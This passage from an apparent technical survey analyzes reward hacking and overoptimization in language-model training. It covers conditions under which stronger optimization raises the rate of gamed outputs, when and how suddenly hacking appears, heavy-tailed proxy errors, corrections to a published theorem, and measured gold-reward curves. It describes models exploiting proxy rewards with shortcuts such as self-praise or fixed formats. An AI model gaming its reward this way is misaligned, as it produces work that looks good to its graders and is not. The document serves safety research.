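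This structure also appears in the economic theory of choice under uncertainty. Athey (2002), in *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the direction of change from the properties of a utility function and a probability distribution. One class of her results relies on log-supermodularity, meaning that a function's logarithm is supermodular. The weight exp(s · r) has this property because its logarithm is s · r, and a higher score adds more to s · r when s is larger. Athey (1998), in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, looks for the weakest conditions on a pair of functions that together guarantee a prediction. Here the pair is the weight exp(s · r) and the share q(r).

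Athey's other class, which relies on single crossing, suggests a weaker guarantee for gaming. If, for some level c such as 40%, q(r) is at most c for all scores below some r₀ and at least c for all scores from r₀ up, then the gaming rate never drops below c once it has reached c. Multiplying γ(s) − c by the positive number Z_s · exp(−s · r₀) gives a sum over scores in which each term contains (q(r) − c) · exp(s · (r − r₀)). Terms for scores below r₀ are negative or zero and shrink towards zero as s rises, while the other terms are positive or zero and never shrink. So the sum never falls, and once it reaches zero it stays at or above zero.

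For example, suppose the gaming rate is 0% among outputs that score 0, 90% among those that score 1, and 50% among those that score 2. The overall gaming rate can rise above 50% and then fall back to 50%, but once it has passed 40% it stays above 40%. By the same argument, setting c to the base policy's gaming rate gives a condition under which optimization can never bring gaming below its starting level.

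### Best-of-n and repeated reversals

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n also shifts scores in the likelihood-ratio order, so the score-level condition applies to it too, with n in place of s. But the size of the effect can differ a lot. In the case where hacks score 1 and solutions score 2, best-of-n returns a hack if the n draws include at least one hack and no solution. This has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ, which peaks at 71% for n = 25. The penalized policy's probability of returning a hack never exceeds 32%.

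The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while the penalized objective also uses their size. Under the penalized objective, an honest solution's extra point raises the ratio of solutions to hacks while failures are still common. Best-of-n gives solutions no such boost, and at n = 25 there is still a 78% chance that none of the draws is a solution.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that under such a shift the average of any bounded, non-negative quantity either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. They are interested in the true reward, but a gaming rate is also bounded and non-negative, and it can reverse more than once. Suppose the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 have base weights of 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000001, and that all outputs scoring 1 or 3 are hacks and all others are honest. The gaming rate rises from 9% to 61% at s = 3.45, falls to 38% at s =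 5.76, and rises again to 76% at s = 8.06. An agent like this would first find a low-scoring exploit, then learn to do the task, and then find a higher-scoring exploit. The theorem therefore needs a restriction on how the quantity varies with the score.

### Many prompts

A training run usually covers many prompts, and the formula applies to each one separately. The average gaming rate therefore changes at a speed equal to the average of the within-prompt covariances. Differences in score between prompts do not affect this speed, because the agent cannot choose its prompts.

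Pooling outputs across prompts can therefore give the wrong sign. Suppose that on an easy prompt every output is honest and scores 1, while on a hard prompt 90% of outputs fail and score 0, and 10% are hacks that score 0.5. Across both prompts, the hacks average 0.5 and the other outputs about 0.53, so optimization appears to reduce gaming. But hacks score highest on the hard prompt, so optimization raises the average gaming rate from 5% towards 50%. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by comparing scores within each prompt.

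If the share of gamed outputs never falls as the score rises on any prompt, then the gaming rate never falls as s rises, either on a single prompt or on average. The weaker guarantee, that the rate never falls back through a level c, can hold on every prompt and still fail for the average. Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, point out that the sum of two single-crossing functions need not be single crossing. For example, as s rises, gaming might go from 30% to 60% to 45% on one prompt and from 10% to 30% to 30% on another. Neither rate falls back through 40%, but their average rises from 20% to 45% and then falls to 37.5%.

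### Why gaming can appear suddenly

Knowing that gaming will rise does not tell us when. Dividing the covariance identity by γ · (1 − γ) shows that the log-odds of gaming, log(γ/(1 − γ)), change at the speed m₁ − m₀. If hacks always score D more than everything else, the log-odds grow as s · D:

log(γ(s)/(1 − γ(s))) = log(γ(0)/(1 − γ(0))) + s · D.

If the base policy produces a hack once in a million outputs and D = 1, the hack's share of outputs is 0.015% at s = 5, 2% at s = 10, 50% near s = 13.8 and 90% at s = 16. Someone who tested the agent on a thousand outputs at s = 5 would most likely see no gaming, although the odds of the hack would already have grown by a factor of 148. The log-odds rise linearly with s, so the jump appears only when we plot the rate itself.

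Doubling D halves the optimization strength at which a hack takes over. Making the hack ten times rarer under the base policy raises that strength by only 2.3/D, because it depends on the logarithm of the rarity.

In practice, the hack's advantage seldom stays constant, because the other outputs improve too. Suppose 20% of the base policy's outputs are honest solutions that score 1, one in a million is a hack that also scores 1, and the rest are failures that score 0. Stronger optimization makes the hack more common relative to the failures but not relative to the honest solutions, so its share levels off at about five in a million. If the hack scores 1.1 instead, it eventually dominates, but its advantage over the honest solutions is only 0.1, so it doesn't reach half of the outputs until near s = 122.

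This competition may explain a finding in *SimHack*. The researchers trained language models on programming problems in different orders. Hacking became dominant earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other orders. This order leaves the difficult problems for late in training, and the researchers suggest that correct solutions to those problems are rarer and so compete less with hacks.

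The training method also affects the timing. Natural policy gradient adjusts each training step for how much it changes the policy. In the simplest setting, the agent makes a single decision and each possible output has its own adjustable parameter (the tabular case). If we calculate the averages exactly, a step of size η multiplies the weight of each output y by exp(η · R̂(y)). After k steps, the policy is proportional to π0 · exp(ηk · R̂), so the training time ηk corresponds to s.

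Ordinary policy gradient also scales each output's update by that output's current probability, so rare outputs grow slowly. With one hack and one alternative, the log-odds of the hack grow at 2γ(1 − γ) · D instead of D. For the one-in-a-million hack with D = 1, the time to reach 50% rises from 13.8 to about 500,000 units, and the final rise from 10% to 50% takes less than 7. The gaming rate moves in the same direction under both methods, but under ordinary policy gradient the rise starts much later and is far more abrupt relative to the wait before it.

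Language models share parameters across outputs, so neither calculation describes them exactly. Even a run that almost maximizes the penalized objective can miss the predicted gaming rate. By the identity behind the formula for π_s, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also uses, a policy μ falls short of the maximum by KL(μ ‖ π_s)/s. If this shortfall is ε, Pinsker's inequality implies that the gaming rate can be off by up to √(s · ε/2). At s = 4, a shortfall of 0.01 allows an error of up to 14 percentage points.

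### Onset in training runs

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an experiment that let them control the advantage of a shortcut. A language model graded another model's answers, and a second grader added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers tried each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

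Six of the eight runs developed reward hacking. It began between steps 68 and 478, and in five of the six runs use of the shortcut then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. When it began depended on how the feature was related to honest success early in training. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking with it began after step 450 on both datasets. Blessings and particular words were about equally common in both kinds of answers, and hacking with them began between steps 68 and 116.

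The covariance identity predicts this pattern. The shortcut's advantage is the 0.5 bonus plus the average ordinary grade of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. If answers with the feature tend to be worse, the advantage is smaller and the log-odds grow more slowly.

The same experiment also shows where the formula fails. If only the advantage mattered, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 should make the shortcut spread about three times as fast, provided the ordinary grades are similar. But for the fixed format on the instruction dataset, the shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whatever the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format being hard to produce. When asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The formula assumes that training can make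 any output more likely with equal ease.

For each training prompt, *SimHack* starts from the same initial log-odds of hacking and of correct solutions as the formula, then adds an offset that changes during training. The offsets are fitted to earlier runs and include an effect the formula leaves out, which is that a hack on one prompt makes hacks on other prompts more likely. In the paper's 325 runs, a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach the point where half its attempts were hacks. The learning rate and other parts of the training setup also moved this point when the starting model was the same.

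Chance also affects when hacking begins. When the researchers used five real runs to predict the typical onset in five more runs with an identical setup, the average error was 23.5%. The simulator, trained on ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11.3%. Signals inside the model may give some warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a probe score rises about 40 training steps before the hacking rate does. Abrupt changes also appear across models of increasing capability.

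### Hacks that training never samples

The formula reweights every output π0 can produce, however rare, but a training run can only reinforce outputs it has sampled. If a hack has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including it, and three million have a 95% chance. Until the run samples the hack, its higher score has no effect. Meanwhile, training makes other high-scoring outputs more likely, which can make the hack even rarer.

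The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 attempts each, so a one-in-a-million hack would turn up in only about 6% of them. Most runs would show no gaming of this kind, even if the hack scored higher than everything else and the formula predicted that it would take over. The researchers also varied the number of attempts per prompt between 16 and 64. They found that more attempts could make gaming start earlier, which they attribute to the greater chance of finding a rare hack. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that two of their eight runs never developed hacking because the rewarded features were too rare.

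A little exposure to gaming before reinforcement learning can remove this barrier. In the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, about 1.2% of the imitation examples were gamed. If a model picks up the hack at that rate, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will use it. With D = 1, the optimization strength at which the gaming rate reaches half also falls from 13.8 to 4.4.

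## When does stronger optimization lower the true reward?

The average true reward follows the same kind of identity as the gaming rate. Under the penalized training objective, it changes with the optimization strength s at the speed

dE_{π_s}[R]/ds = Cov_{π_s}(R, R̂),

the covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy. Stronger optimization therefore lowers the true reward exactly when, among the outputs the agent currently produces, higher-scoring ones tend to be worse. This can happen even if the proxy correlates well with the true reward under π0, because optimization changes which outputs the agent produces.

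We can write the proxy as R̂ = R + X, where R is the true reward and X is the proxy's error. Whether stronger optimization lowers R depends on how extreme the errors get and how they relate to R.

### Independent errors

Suppose that under π0 the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, both with an average of zero. The weight exp(s · R̂) is then the product of exp(s · R) and exp(s · X), so optimization reweights R and X separately. Multiplying a normal density by exp(s · r) shifts its average by s times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. This gives

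E[R] = s · Var(R) and E[R̂] = s · (Var(R) + Var(X)).

The KL divergence from π0 is s² · Var(R̂)/2. Solving for s and substituting gives

E[R] = Var(R) · √(2 · KL / Var(R̂)).

The true reward grows linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so it never falls. If both variances are 1, a policy 4 nats from π0 has an average proxy reward of 4 and an average true reward of 2. A perfect proxy would give a true reward of 2.83 at the same divergence. If a measured curve of true reward turns down, some other kind of error must be the cause.

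Only the straight line depends on the normal distribution. If the error is independent of R and the average of exp(s · X) is finite, then R has the same distribution under π_s as it would with a perfect proxy at the same s. As s increases, the average of R rises at a rate equal to the variance of R under π_s, so it never falls. The only harm from the error is that it moves the policy further from π0.

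Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) state a similar result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true reward has no upper limit and the error is independent and light-tailed, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero. They count an exponential tail as light, but if the error X is exponential with mean 1, the average of exp(s · X) is infinite when s is 1 or more. The result holds at every s only if the tail is lighter than any exponential.

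### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Power laws are an example. When the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under π0, Z_s is infinite for every positive s. The penalized objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues show how a policy can exploit this by moving a small share of its probability, proportional to 1/t, onto outputs that score above a very high threshold t. As t grows, the share shrinks as fast as the scores rise, so the gain in average proxy reward stays about the same while the KL divergence goes to zero.

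Suppose proxy scores start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³, so they average 1.5. Moving 1% of the probability onto outputs that score above 1,000 raises the average by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Moving one part in 100,000 onto outputs that score above a million also raises the average by about 15, but produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

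Almost all of this policy's outputs are the same as before, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays close to the base policy's, even though the average proxy reward is eleven times higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Their proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

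The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward could still rise. They are more worried about training runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target. They consider an agent that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks, and how high its hacks score. At a fixed divergence, the agent gains the most proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme and letting quality fall back towards the base level.

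A language model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its scores have a maximum and Z_s is finite. The argument still applies if the scores are heavy-tailed up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous.

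They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is evidence against a heavy tail in the range they searched, but they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The test also measures the tail of the proxy, so the tail of the error can only be inferred.

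### Heavy-tailed errors and selection

Replacing each positive score with its logarithm can turn a heavy tail into a light one, but best-of-n would still choose the same outputs because their ranking doesn't change. For best-of-n, the tail therefore matters only insofar as it affects how good the outputs at each score are.

Suppose an output's score r is its true reward plus an independent error with density f. If the true reward is either a or b, where b is larger, the odds that it is b are proportional to f(r − b)/f(r − a). If log f is concave, as for a normal error, this ratio rises with r, so higher-scoring outputs are better on average. If the error is exponential, the ratio doesn't depend on r, as long as both errors are possible. In the tail of a power law, log f is convex and the ratio falls as r rises. A higher score is then weaker evidence of quality, because the error needed to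 reach it is almost as likely for a bad output as for a good one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a designer who keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold. In their simplest case, the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. As the threshold rises, the average true reward rises at first and then stays constant, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if it is 1. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection neither raises nor lowers the true reward. Goodhart's law is strong, in their terms, when proxy and true reward are negatively correlated among the top outputs.

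A power-law error has this stronger effect. Suppose the error is at least 0.1 and exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³, so it averages 0.15. The top 8% of outputs then have an average true reward of 0.92, but the top 0.04% average only 0.67 and the top 0.001% average 0.56. As selection becomes stricter, the average approaches 0.5, its value without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer from their power-law results that selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward before selection. Even with a correlation of 0.99, this rule would limit selection to no fewer than the top 14%. The rule is too cautious in the example above, where the correlation is 0.96. Selection would stop at the top 30%, where the true reward averages 0.84, although that average keeps rising until about the top 8%.

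The effect of stronger optimization depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if both follow power laws and the true reward has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true reward among the top outputs approaches 1. An extreme score is then much more likely to come from an exceptionally good output than from an exceptionally large error.

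A method that gives more weight to higher scores can push the average true reward below the base policy's only if the error in the score is related to the true reward. If the error is independent, however heavy its tail, outputs with a higher true reward are always at least as likely to reach a given score, so on average they never lose weight relative to worse ones.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

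If the true reward R and the error X are jointly normal, whether or not they are independent, the average true reward is s · Cov(R, R̂), with the covariance taken under π0. It rises with s if the proxy and true reward are positively correlated under π0, and falls with s if they are negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a matching result for outputs above a threshold. They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation.

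They also show that the correlation among the outputs above the threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, while their average true reward keeps growing. They call this case benign. Finding almost no correlation among the best-scoring outputs therefore doesn't show that more selection would do harm.

Without joint normality, an initial positive correlation guarantees much less. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with variance 4 for outputs in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward.

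The average true reward falls at first as selection gets stricter. It is 0.74 for outputs that score above 1 but 0.31 for those that score above 3.5, because most of the latter are ordinary outputs with large errors. After reaching a low point, the average climbs slowly towards 1, although Kwa and colleagues say that it tends to 0. It climbs because the ordinary outputs with a true reward close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score, so they eventually dominate. With an exact proxy, the average would grow without limit.

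Kwa and colleagues think dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues found that optimizing reward models eventually lowers the gold reward, although the public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed. Outputs with large errors may have features that the proxy rewards and the designers dislike. Kwa and colleagues also suggest that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the public models.

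The true reward can also fall to its minimum. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true reward is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and large errors are most likely when the true reward is close to zero. For one choice of parameters, outputs that score above 20 have a mean true reward of about 0.0025.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that in this example an error with a lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster as the threshold rises. But fewer outputs also pass the threshold when the tail is lighter. If we measure pressure by the share of outputs selected, the difference disappears once selection is very strict, because the average true reward of the selected outputs is then nearly equal to that share, whatever the tail. In the case above, the outputs that score above 20 are the top 0.25%. So their result, which also concerns very high thresholds, doesn't mean that lighter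 tails are more dangerous at a given level of selection.

If the true reward has no minimum, it can fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has the same average and variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail where the true reward is lower. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the selected outputs comes from the levels with the lowest true reward, because their tails are heaviest.

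They also simulate a recommender system where such a dependence arises naturally. The system shows a user content over 100 rounds and adjusts it after each reaction by an amount called the step size, while the user's preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy is the satisfaction of a simulated user whose preferences drift slowly, and the true reward is that of a user whose preferences drift more quickly.

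Across 100,000 random step sizes, the correlation between proxy reward and true reward was 0.8. The step size with the highest proxy reward had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the option with the highest proxy reward can be nearly worthless even when the correlation is 0.8.

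### The claim that the true reward turns only once

When stronger optimization lowers the true reward, the decline is not always permanent. Under best-of-n, the average true reward can change direction more than once as n increases, contrary to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that allows at most one change. The gaming rate can also change direction more than once under the penalized policy.

To set up the claim, give each output a rank x between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. Let r(x) be the average true reward at rank x. If there are no ties, the highest of n ranks has density n · x^(n−1), so the average true reward under best-of-n is

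f(n) = ∫ r(x) · n · x^(n−1) dx,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues assume only that r is bounded and non-negative, and adding a constant can make any bounded reward non-negative. They conclude that f either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls (which they call reward hacking), or falls and then rises (which they call reward grokking). They say the slopes of r at the lowest and highest ranks determine whether f rises or falls at the start and at the end, respectively.

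Their proof writes the slope of f as the average of r(x) · ψ(x, n), where ψ(x, n) = 1/n + log x measures how quickly the probability of rank x grows with n. At any n, this product changes sign at most once as x rises, from negative to positive. The proof then applies a theorem of Samuel Karlin. If a fixed function h(x) changes sign once as x rises, then its average under a family of distributions like this one changes sign at most once as n rises.

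But Karlin's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires a fixed function and r(x) · ψ(x, n) depends on n. Its sign changes at x = exp(−1/n), which is 0.37 for n = 1, 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100.

The argument would also rule out reward hacking altogether. By Karlin's theorem, when the average does change sign, it does so in the same order as the function, here from negative to positive. The true reward could then fall and later rise, but it could never rise and later fall, as it does in reward hacking. Even so, Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim that the true reward turns at most once in their NeurIPS 2025 slides.

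A counterexample shows that the claim itself is false. Let r(x) = x − x⁵ + x⁵⁰. Then

f(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+5) + n/(n+50),

which has these values:

| n | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.353 | 0.432 | 0.409 | 0.704 | 0.956 |

The true reward rises until n = 3, falls until n = 10, and then rises towards 1. An agent might behave like this if an easy exploit scored fairly high but real solutions scored higher still. Along the ranking, r climbs to 0.53 at rank 0.67, drops to 0.25 at rank 0.94, and reaches 1 at the top. Under Khalaf and colleagues' rule, f would rise throughout because r slopes upwards at both ends.

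The rule can also get the starting direction wrong when r has only one turn. If r(x) = 1 − (x − 0.2)², then r rises at the lowest ranks and falls at the highest, so the rule predicts a rise followed by a fall. But the average true reward drops immediately, from 0.827 for a single draw to 0.727 for the better of two, because best-of-2 already puts most of its weight above the peak at rank 0.2.

### Counting turns along the ranking

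A corrected version of the theorem follows from integrating f(n) by parts:

f(n) = r(1) − ∫ r′(x) · xⁿ dx.

Differentiating with respect to n gives

f′(n) = ∫ r′(x) · xⁿ · (−log x) dx.

Now n appears only in xⁿ. The remaining factor, r′(x) · (−log x), has the same sign as r′(x) because −log x is positive between 0 and 1. Karlin's theorem therefore applies, and f′ changes sign no more often than r′ does. This means that as n rises, the average true reward switches between rising and falling no more often than r does along the proxy ranking.

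If r never falls, then f never falls. If r rises to a single peak and then falls, f can rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise and then fall, but it can't rise again after falling. In the counterexample, r changes direction twice, and so does f.

The number of turns in r is only an upper limit on the number of turns in f, because best-of-n averages over many ranks and can smooth out a dip. If we replace x⁵⁰ with x²⁰ in the counterexample, r still falls from 0.54 at about rank 0.68 to 0.43 at about rank 0.89, but f rises at every n.

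The penalized policy has a similar guarantee when the average true reward has a single peak, rising and then falling as the proxy score increases. This average crosses any fixed level at most twice, first upwards and then downwards. By the argument the previous section used for a level c, the average under π_s also crosses each level at most twice as s rises, in the same order, so it can't fall and then recover.

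Khalaf and colleagues built a single peak into the true reward in their main synthetic experiment. A language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers set the true reward equal to this proxy score except among the top-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. As the corrected theorem predicts, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased.

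Even a small region where the proxy and true reward disagree can greatly lower the true reward once n is large enough for best-of-n to select outputs from it often. Suppose the true reward equals an output's percentile rank under the proxy up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to zero at the top. The expected true reward under best-of-n peaks at 0.72 for n = 6 and drops to 0.19 at n = 100, because the best of 100 draws comes from the top 5% of outputs more than 99% of the time.

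In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used an established reward model as the true reward and trained small proxy models on its preferences between pairs of responses. They used 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, and in half of the settings they randomly reversed 25% of the labels. They then used each proxy to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. As optimization increased, the true reward rose and then fell in some runs, and fell from the start in others.

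The NeurIPS slides add experiments on two question-answering benchmarks with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The results show that the single-turn shapes occur in practice, but they can't establish that no other shape occurs, because a proxy with one peak along its ranking would produce the single-turn shapes whether or not the general claim is true.

The claim that the true reward turns only once therefore rests on an assumption about the proxy, which has to hold for the average over all prompts. Suppose half of the prompts have r(x) = x − x⁵, which has one peak, and the other half have r(x) = x⁵⁰, which only rises. Their average is half the function in the counterexample, so the average true reward turns twice, although neither kind of prompt has more than one turn. Someone who chose n by finding a point where the slope is zero could stop near n = 3 and miss the much higher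 true reward at n = 100.

A later recovery may not last either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated the average true reward numerically for a true reward uniform between 0 and 1 and a log-normal error (one whose logarithm is normally distributed). As selection strengthens, the average rises, falls, and then rises above its earlier peak, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, a theorem by Kwa and colleagues on selection with independent errors implies that the average must eventually return to 0.5, so any second rise must end in another fall.

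Experiments with a limited n provide little evidence about the very highest-scoring outputs. The best of 100 draws has only about a 1% chance of being among the top 0.01% of outputs, while the best of 100,000 is almost certain to be. The trend in true reward at n = 100 could therefore reverse at higher n, with a decline turning into a recovery if the best-scoring outputs are real solutions, or a rise turning into a collapse if they are exploits.

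## What do measured curves of true reward show as optimization increases?

Gao and colleagues made the first extensive measurements of true reward under increasing optimization. On average, true reward rose to a peak and then fell. Later researchers found the same shape with other training methods and kinds of reward, but also found many runs in which true reward never fell.

### The gold-model experiment

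Measuring such a curve with human judges would be expensive, because the differences are small and each point needs many judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

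The curves are smooth only as averages over many questions. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
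| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and rises again. The example also shows a limit of the design, because the gold model scores the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that their curves leave out overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

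R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The β term bends the curve below the straight line that independent normal errors would give. Gao and colleagues think it arises mostly because optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

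Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β · d, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (By the formula, α/(2β) is the distance at the maximum, though a figure caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β · log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β · exp(α/β − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The gold reward is 1.25 at the peak and still 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and it would return to the base policy's level only at about 200 billion samples. The gold reward can therefore fall under best-of-n, but only slightly at any number of samples that people use. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy. Under its law, the gold reward returns to the base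 policy's level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the law for best-of-n after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then passed a demanding test by predicting the gold reward well up to n = 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which is implausible, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

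When α and β are positive, both formulas have exactly one peak, after which the reward falls without limit. Fitting either one therefore can't reveal a later recovery, and neither can hold at very large d if the true reward has a minimum.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models had a smaller β under both methods. For best-of-n, α and β both changed roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the shift in the peak came entirely from β. The shift can be large because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

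More preference data also helped, though α and β changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not change it.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But both policies had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

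A KL penalty during reinforcement learning acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence without improving the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during optimization should postpone the fall. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the law for reinforcement learning gives a total of

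d · (α − β · log d + β · log k),

which is β · d · log k more than a single round over the same distance. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied such retraining and found that overoptimization tended to shrink over successive rounds, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. If β falls from round to round, the formula understates the benefit. Wolf and colleagues also found that the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization, depending on how they initialized it in each round.

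### Training without a separate reward model

The formula π_s ∝ π0 · exp(s · R̂) can also be solved for the reward. A policy π is optimal for the implied reward (1/s) · log(π(y)/π0(y)), plus a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy until the implied reward predicts which of two answers people preferred. The related methods IPO and SLiC use the same implied reward but penalize wrong predictions differently.

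Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven penalty strengths. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

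As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The rise and fall that recurs across methods is therefore better supported than any single curve.

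Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their law for best-of-n, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data thus support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula describes it.

The fall occurs even though these methods never use a reward model to score new outputs. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to how little the training data constrain the policy. A preference pair affects only the relative odds of the two answers in it. Suppose there are three possible answers, the base policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one preference for the first over the second and one for the reverse. Then every policy that makes those two answers equally likely fits the data equally well, including one that almost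 always gives the third answer. In a small simulation with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

### Language models as judges

Newer experiments use a language model's written verdict as the reward. In Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a judge model compares two stories by the model in training, which then learns to write more like the winner. The gold judge has 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes. The proxy judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold judge's verdicts. Some proxy judges reason in writing first, and others give a verdict immediately. The researchers summarized the results as Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into scores, as in chess.

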